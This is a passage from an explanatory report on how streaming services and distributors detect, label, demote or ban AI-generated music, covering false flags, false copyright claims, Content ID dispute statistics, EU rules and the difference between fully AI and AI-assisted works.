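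Both accounts come from the musicians, and nobody outside TuneCore has seen what its software found. Zao got its answer by complaining publicly, which an unknown band could hardly do. A rule about conduct would probably have spared both acts, because neither was uploading in bulk or buying fake streams.

Musicians complained in October 2026 that DistroKid, another distributor, had removed their original songs without notice. There is no evidence that an AI detector was involved, so this case does not belong on the list above. *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026), an article distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), relays The Verge's report that the removals followed copyright claims by Universal Music Group, which is suing DistroKid. DistroKid confirmed that it had removed a small number of recordings over those claims, denied Universal's allegations in the lawsuit and said it was trying to limit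 the disruption. One musician said he lost a song for supposedly sampling a track that came out two years after his own, which, if true, is a mistake about who copied whom.

The evidence about Bandcamp, a music shop that has banned AI-generated music, is weaker still. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* collected posts from people who said Bandcamp had deleted their accounts, but nobody has verified most of the claims. Some people who complain of a wrong flag will have used AI.

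Sometimes a flagged song stays available but earns less. YouTube now excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, according to Diab, and the streaming service TIDAL pays no royalties on them. If Deezer wrongly classifies a song as AI and stops recommending it, its plays will drop, and the musician may have no way to tell whether the AI label or the song itself caused the drop.

### A folk song and a false claim

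Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded 50 seconds of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and posted it on YouTube, where it got about 125,000 views. In October 2026, YouTube removed the video after a copyright complaint from Media Nov Records, a company founded in 2025. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that her two counter-notifications, YouTube's form for contesting a removal, both failed.

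Then the news site 404 Media contacted Media Nov, which said it ran 500 channels. Those that 404 Media looked at were full of AI imagery and repetitive electronic music. The company asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. A few minutes later it withdrew its complaint, explaining that the video had received no views. It never said which of its works she had allegedly copied. YouTube restored the video about a day later.

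Someone used the music distributor Vydia's Content ID access to claim several videos by the North Carolina singer Murphy Campbell, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). The songs in the videos had long been in the public domain, but YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners.

Vydia released the claims and banned the person responsible. According to Daily AI News, its spokesperson, Roy LaManna, said that only 0.02% of its more than six million Content ID claims had turned out to be invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, counting only the errors that somebody caught.

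Neither singer's problem came from an AI detector. Traditional songs are vulnerable because many people record the same tune, and the first to register a recording with matching software can end up claiming the others' recordings. A new company can use a generator to make and register thousands of recordings.

### The disputes that nobody files

YouTube's own statistics suggest that wrong flags are very rare. Van der Sar reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51%. They won 67% of those disputes. Of those who lost and appealed, 75% won the appeal.

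Multiplying the first two percentages gives the share of all claims that uploaders overturned, 0.35%, or about 8.7 million claims. This is not a reliable error rate, because some undisputed claims are wrong and some overturned claims were correct.

Under the rules in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days, and YouTube counts this as a win for the uploader. Some of these claimants may have been right but too busy to reply, so uploaders' 67% win rate is probably higher than the share of disputed claims that were wrong.

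The larger uncertainty is about the 99.49% of claims that creators didn't dispute. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that creators often don't dispute claims because they are afraid of losing their channels. YouTube's procedure gives them some reason to be afraid. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, a claimant who rejects an appeal can file a formal removal request, and if that request is valid, the channel gets a copyright strike. Most claims also leave the video online and only redirect its advertising revenue, so someone whose video earns a few cents has little reason to dispute one.

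YouTube's figures support this. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through its public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. One reason is that the form attracts more abuse. YouTube judged that over 6% of the videos targeted through it in the second half of 2023 were subject to likely false ownership claims. But a removal also takes down the whole video and threatens the channel, so uploaders have more reason to fight it, and the dispute rate reflects what they stand to lose as well as how often the software errs.

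If 1% of the undisputed Content ID claims in 2025 were wrong, that would be about 25 million wrong claims, nearly three times as many as uploaders overturned. Only outside tests can show how many were actually wrong. Bechtold and colleagues tested Content ID with private uploads and found that it misses many copies. They also found an over-enforcement rate of 45%, which they blame on copyright trolls, people who claim works they don't own. Their test videos were not a random sample of uploads, so the 45% rate can't be applied to all 2.5 billion claims. But it does show that some kinds of material can have many wrong claims even when the dispute rate is low.

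### Reasons, appeals and evidence

Papa Michigan and Shokin both had to guess what evidence would help. Papa Michigan knew which song TuneCore objected to but not what in it had looked artificial. Shokin didn't know which work she had supposedly copied, although she knew who had complained.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires an online service to tell users why when it removes their material, demotes it or cuts off payment because the material breaks the law or the service's terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision and whether the service used automated means. Larger platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't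 bind the platform.

The Act therefore covers more than removal. If Instagram demotes a European photographer's picture as unlabelled AI, she has a right to reasons and to have a person involved in handling her complaint. The Act may not help a musician whose distributor rejects a song, because the complaint rules apply to platforms that publish users' material to the public, and a distributor passes songs on to other services.

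The EU's 2019 copyright directive also requires owners who make copyright claims on large video-sharing services to justify their requests to block a work, and it requires a person to review decisions to block or remove the work. Under the first requirement, Media Nov would have had to identify the work it was relying on before Shokin had to prove anything.

A quick answer matters as much to creators as the right to be heard. On YouTube, a claimant has 30 days to answer a dispute and another seven to answer an appeal. If a claim blocks a video, its creator can skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal, which shortens the wait to seven days. This is sensible because a blocked video loses its audience while the parties argue. TuneCore could do something similar for albums with a release date.

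Creators can also prepare evidence before anyone accuses them. Mullings recommends video of the recording session, screenshots from the editing software and the separate recordings of each instrument, known as stems. PhotoWorkout notes that the World Press Photo contest asks for the camera's original file and the frames taken before and after it. Writers can show a document's editing history.

Such evidence doesn't always work. A producer complained in September 2026 that the Chinese service QQ Music had labelled his songs as AI-generated, including one from 2016. He uses VOCALOID, software that synthesises singing from notes and lyrics that a person enters. 凤凰网 reported that the service asked for more proof for some songs even after he had sent the stems. Stems are also weaker evidence now that some music generators can export them.

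The certification company ProudlyHuman runs several text detectors on work that an author submits, has a person review unclear cases and allows appeals. When a work fails, the company says only that it could not confirm that a human wrote it. Its founder, Alan Finkel, told the Reuters Institute that an applicant might have "failed for the wrong reasons". A platform could word its notices the same way, and ask for evidence before it cuts anyone's reach or pay.

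Asking for evidence would also help YouTube tell an original writer from someone who paraphrased her, which a detector can't do. The flood essayist could send her drafts and notes if YouTube suspected her voice-only channel. The man who paraphrased her essay would have to produce a chat that began with it, invent a history for his script, or admit that he had none.

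## Works made partly by people and partly by models

Even if a detector could identify without error which sounds in a song came from a model, a music service would have to decide how much AI is too much. That choice affects many musicians. In a survey of more than 5,000 independent artists by the distributor Ditto Music, 47% used AI somewhere in their process (cited in Boles, 2026, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*).

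### Where the companies draw the line

YouTube's December 2026 rule applies only to "fully AI" tracks, which no longer get a share of subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. They can still earn advertising money if they meet YouTube's originality rules. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). YouTube identifies fully AI tracks with its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks.

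When Boles wrote on December 5, YouTube had not explained how it distinguishes "fully" from "assisted", or how a musician could contest a classification. The best clue to the distinction is the three categories that YouTube Music introduced in October. According to *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector* (Houghton, 2026), "Partly Gen AI" covers tracks that combine AI with human vocals, instruments or songwriting, and Auto-Tune counts as "No Gen AI".

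The test for the AI label that listeners see is looser than the test for losing subscription money. YouTube Music labels songs "primarily" created by AI, for example when a model produced both the composition and the vocals (McNeal, 2026, in *Hate AI songs?*). A song with a generated tune and voice and a human guitarist could therefore carry the label and still earn subscription money. That is reasonable, since a label harms a musician less than losing pay does.

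Diab told the Financial Times that cheap AI tracks were taking money from human artists, but that the effect so far was not significant. Judging by Deezer's figures, both could be true. If 100,000 plays shared $1,000 and AI tracks made up 3% of those plays, excluding them would raise the payment for each remaining play from 1 cent to about 1.03 cents.

Tidal started with a similar rule. From July 15, 2026 it stopped paying royalties on fully AI tracks and tagged them, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026). In November it announced that it would reject and remove such tracks from December 9, while still accepting AI-assisted ones. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reports that 43% of the tracks Tidal received in the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated, and that the ban would delete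 29 million songs. (Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, puts the number at roughly 27 million.)

AI tracks kept arriving after Tidal stopped paying for them. One likely reason is that distributors send the same song to many services, so an uploader who hopes to earn money elsewhere has no reason to leave Tidal out. YouTube pays out far more than Tidal, so its rule may discourage more people, but the rule leaves advertising money available.

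Deezer also restricts only fully AI-generated tracks, which it labels and keeps out of recommendations. Since August 2, 2026, Snapchat has similarly barred wholly AI-generated videos from recommendation on Spotlight, its feed of short public videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Donatas Smailys, who runs a marketplace for creator-made videos, told the site that platforms are really enforcing a requirement that a real person be on camera. That interpretation benefits his business. Even if he is right about most videos, it doesn't settle how platforms treat someone who writes and narrates her own story but has a model generate the pictures.

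Apple Music asks for disclosure but sets no limit on AI use. Record labels and distributors tag artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos when AI generated a "material portion" of them. The tags were optional at first, but Apple plans to make them mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Apple puts AI disclosure responsibility on labels and distributors*. In August 2026, Apple told the industry that it would also show listeners a "Made With AI" label on music "materially generated using AI". Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) quotes that phrase and adds "whatever that means".

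ARIA, the Australian recording industry's trade body, publishes a stricter and clearer definition. It classes a track as AI-generated if a model produced the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. To count as AI-assisted, a track needs a human lead vocal and human performances on the primary instruments.

### One song in five versions

Suppose a songwriter records a song about the flood. The first column of the table lists what a model does in each version, and she does the rest. In the fourth version, she cuts a verse from a finished AI song and moves the chorus. The second column combines YouTube's subscription rule, Tidal's ban and Deezer's labelling because all three apply only to fully AI tracks.

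| What the model did | YouTube, Tidal, Deezer | ARIA definition | Apple tags | TuneCore | What she can own in the U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the lyrics | Not affected | AI-assisted | Composition | No clear answer | The tune and her recording, not the words |
| Played the backing track | Not affected | AI-generated | Track | Probably blocked if the generator was unlicensed | The words, tune and her vocal, not the backing |
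| Sang | Not affected | AI-generated | Track | Probably blocked if the generator was unlicensed | The words, tune and her playing, not the voice |
| Made the whole song, which she then edited | No clear answer | AI-generated | Track and composition | Blocked if the generator was unlicensed | Her edits, if they are creative enough |
| Made the whole song from her prompt | YouTube withholds subscription pay, Tidal removes it, Deezer labels it | AI-generated | Track and composition | Blocked if the generator was unlicensed | Nothing |

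The rules differ most on the third version. She wrote the words and the tune and played every instrument, yet ARIA would class the track as AI-generated because a model sang it. YouTube would apparently pay her the same as anyone else. ARIA judges a song by what listeners notice most, while YouTube considers only whether a person made a real contribution.

The answer on Tidal would change if she also had the model play the instruments. Tidal's *AI Policy*, published before the ban, defines AI-generated music by the recording and takes no action over AI compositions. Her song would then be a wholly AI recording of a human composition, and Tidal would probably delete it. YouTube might still count it as partly AI because she wrote it. American law treats the composition and the recording as separate works, so she would keep her copyright in the words and tune whatever Tidal decided. A detector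 that analyzes only the recording could not distinguish her song from one made with a single prompt.

Whether the edited version is "fully" AI depends on whether the word describes only the sounds or also their selection and arrangement. The model made every sound, but a person chose which ones to keep and in what order. The Copyright Office registered Kent Keirsey's picture of a slice of cheese on similar grounds. A song could therefore count as fully AI on a streaming service while its editor holds a narrow copyright in the arrangement of its sounds.

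Tidal's stated purpose is stricter than its rule. RouteNote quotes Tidal as wanting royalties to go to "original works directly produced, written, and performed by people". None of the first three versions quite fits that description, but the rule allows royalties on all of them.

### Adding a triangle

A commenter on Tidal's policy, quoted by iMusician, asked what would happen if someone made an AI song and played the triangle over it. Under the rule's wording, the track would no longer be wholly AI-generated. Boles sees the same problem at YouTube, where uploaders have an obvious reason to add a human vocal or a sampled instrument.

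Tidal acknowledges on its help page, in response to a question about tracks that are "99% AI-generated (or less)", that some partly AI music may go unlabelled. It says it chose the narrow rule because detection technology is limited and it wants to avoid false positives. It plans to extend the rule to "substantially" AI recordings as the technology improves.

Uploaders can get around the rule with little effort. Software could paste one triangle recording into 10,000 three-minute songs in an afternoon, while playing along with them all would take 500 hours. The rule will therefore stop careless uploaders more reliably than determined ones. Services can also catch determined uploaders through their rules on spam and fake streams, which don't depend on how much of a song a person made.

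A good detector would probably find traces of the generator underneath the triangle. It would also find them underneath the human singer in the second version of the flood song, so the traces alone can't distinguish a token contribution from a real one. Somebody has to judge how much the human part matters, as Facebook does for video when it treats a border or caption as too little to make a copied clip original.

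Some companies apply that kind of judgement to music. The distributor MusicHub tries to block releases in which AI does "the majority of the audible creative work". It uses a detector's score to choose which releases to review, but says the score is not definitive proof. Bandcamp prohibits music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026).

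Either rule would catch the triangle player, but both are harder to apply to honest musicians. In the third version of the flood song, the model supplied one of several parts, but it is the part most listeners remember. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a majority or a substantial part of the song. They may also struggle to tell by ear that a model made it. The law firm CMS notes that Bandcamp appears to rely on manual reports and review, and that in a recent study 97% of participants could not tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated.

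Appeals are a problem for people who used some AI. Tidal invites an appeal from an artist whose track it wrongly tagged as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". The woman who sang over a generated backing track could not truthfully say that, though she would have a good case because her recording is not wholly AI-generated. The mistake would also do more harm under the ban, since she would lose the song as well as its royalties. Tidal could solve this by letting artists explain which parts they performed and send the separate recordings.

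### Ordinary production tools

Strict rules worry musicians because software already does much of the routine work in a studio. CMS lists pitch correction, time-stretching and vocal isolation among the tools in common use. For "Now and Then" (2023), the surviving Beatles used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old demo, so the singing is his own and not generated.

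Most published rules exempt tools that assist a musician. DistroKid tells musicians to disclose AI-generated vocals, instruments, lyrics and compositions, but not pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing and mastering. YouTube puts Auto-Tune in its "No Gen AI" category. Diab told Axios that using a generator such as Google's Lyria to help make music does not mean an artist shouldn't earn revenue (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*).

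An exemption helps only if the detector does not flag the exempt work. Bordovský's detector flagged a human recording that he had only passed through a neural compressor. Restoration or mastering tools that process sound similarly might have the same effect. A service that acts only on wholly AI tracks can reduce this risk by requiring a very high score throughout the song. A service that bans AI in "substantial part" has to act on lower scores or on traces in a single section, so it will catch more people who only cleaned up a recording.

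The EU's AI Act draws a similar distinction for companies that make AI tools by exempting standard editing from its marking requirement. The Act has a different test for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A publisher doesn't have to disclose the AI's role if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, even if a model wrote every word. This test depends on who is responsible for the text, which is much easier to establish than the percentage a model wrote.

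Spotify also avoids percentages. In a trial that is optional for artists, it lets distributors mark which role AI filled on a track, such as lyricist, vocalist or instrumentalist. The third version of the flood song would credit the woman as songwriter and instrumentalist and AI as vocalist, which is more informative than "partly AI". Like Apple's tags, these credits rely on honest disclosure. Schmahl, writing about Apple, doubts that a labelling requirement alone will work with suppliers who are careless about disclosure.

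### How much AI, or which AI

TuneCore and its parent company, Believe, block songs they think came from generators trained on unlicensed music. The amount of AI in a song may not matter, since TuneCore's message to Papa Michigan did not allege that a model had made the whole song. If TuneCore disregards the amount, it could block an album track that people wrote and performed except for a guitar solo generated by an unlicensed model, while accepting a song from a licensed generator with no human playing on it.

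The case for a licence rule is that it protects the musicians whose recordings trained the model. A ten-second guitar solo may draw on their work as much as a complete song does, so it makes little sense to excuse the solo because a person sang the rest. The rule also rewards developers who pay for their training data. And people can't get around it by playing a triangle over generated music, because that doesn't give the generator a licence.

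An originality rule may be easier to enforce when a song carries a watermark or signed record. Either can identify the generator that made a sound, but neither can measure how much a person contributed. Without them, the distributor has to rely on a detector, which can miss new generators entirely.

The main objection is that developers are seldom either fully licensed or fully unlicensed. A developer may have a licence from one record company and face a lawsuit from another. Training without a licence may also be lawful, as two American judges held in 2025 for language models trained on books. A distributor that blocks music from unlicensed generators is therefore enforcing its own view of fairness. It is entitled to do so, but musicians need to know which generators it accepts.

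A licence rule would also be awkward for YouTube because its parent company, Google, makes the music generator Lyria. Boles notes that independent artists have sued Google, claiming it trained Lyria 3 on music from YouTube. A rule about the degree of use would let YouTube avoid judging its own company's generator.

The case for a degree rule, which judges a song by how much of it a person made, rests on the interests of listeners and human performers. A generator trained entirely on licensed music could still produce thousands of songs a day and compete with musicians for plays. If YouTube is right that subscribers want their money to support people, how much a person did matters more than whether the developer paid for its data. A degree rule also follows the logic of copyright, which rewards what a person contributed. Its weakness is that any cut-off treats songs just above and just below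 it very differently, which encourages people to add just enough human work to qualify.

A service could reduce that incentive by paying for the parts people made. Streaming services already pay separately for the composition and the recording. If the musician wrote the song and a model performed all of it, a service could pay her as the songwriter and withhold the payment for the recording. But she would then lose money by disclosing the model's part, so the service would need to check anyone who claimed to have done everything themselves.

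TuneCore's rule and YouTube's serve different purposes, and a company could reasonably adopt both. It might refuse music from generators that used artists' work without permission, and limit subscription pay to songs with a substantial human contribution. According to RouteNote, Tidal acknowledged in June that conversations about how to pay for music from licensed models were still evolving.

Neither kind of rule would help the flood essayist. Suppose the songwriter had produced her lyrics by pasting the essay into a chatbot and asking for four verses and a chorus. The platform entries in the first row of the table would stay the same, and the songwriter would keep her subscription royalties because she composed the tune and sang it. The chatbot's training licences wouldn't matter, since the songwriter supplied the essay in her prompt. If the verses kept enough of the essay's expression,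 the essayist could sue for copyright infringement, but she would first have to recognise her story in the song.
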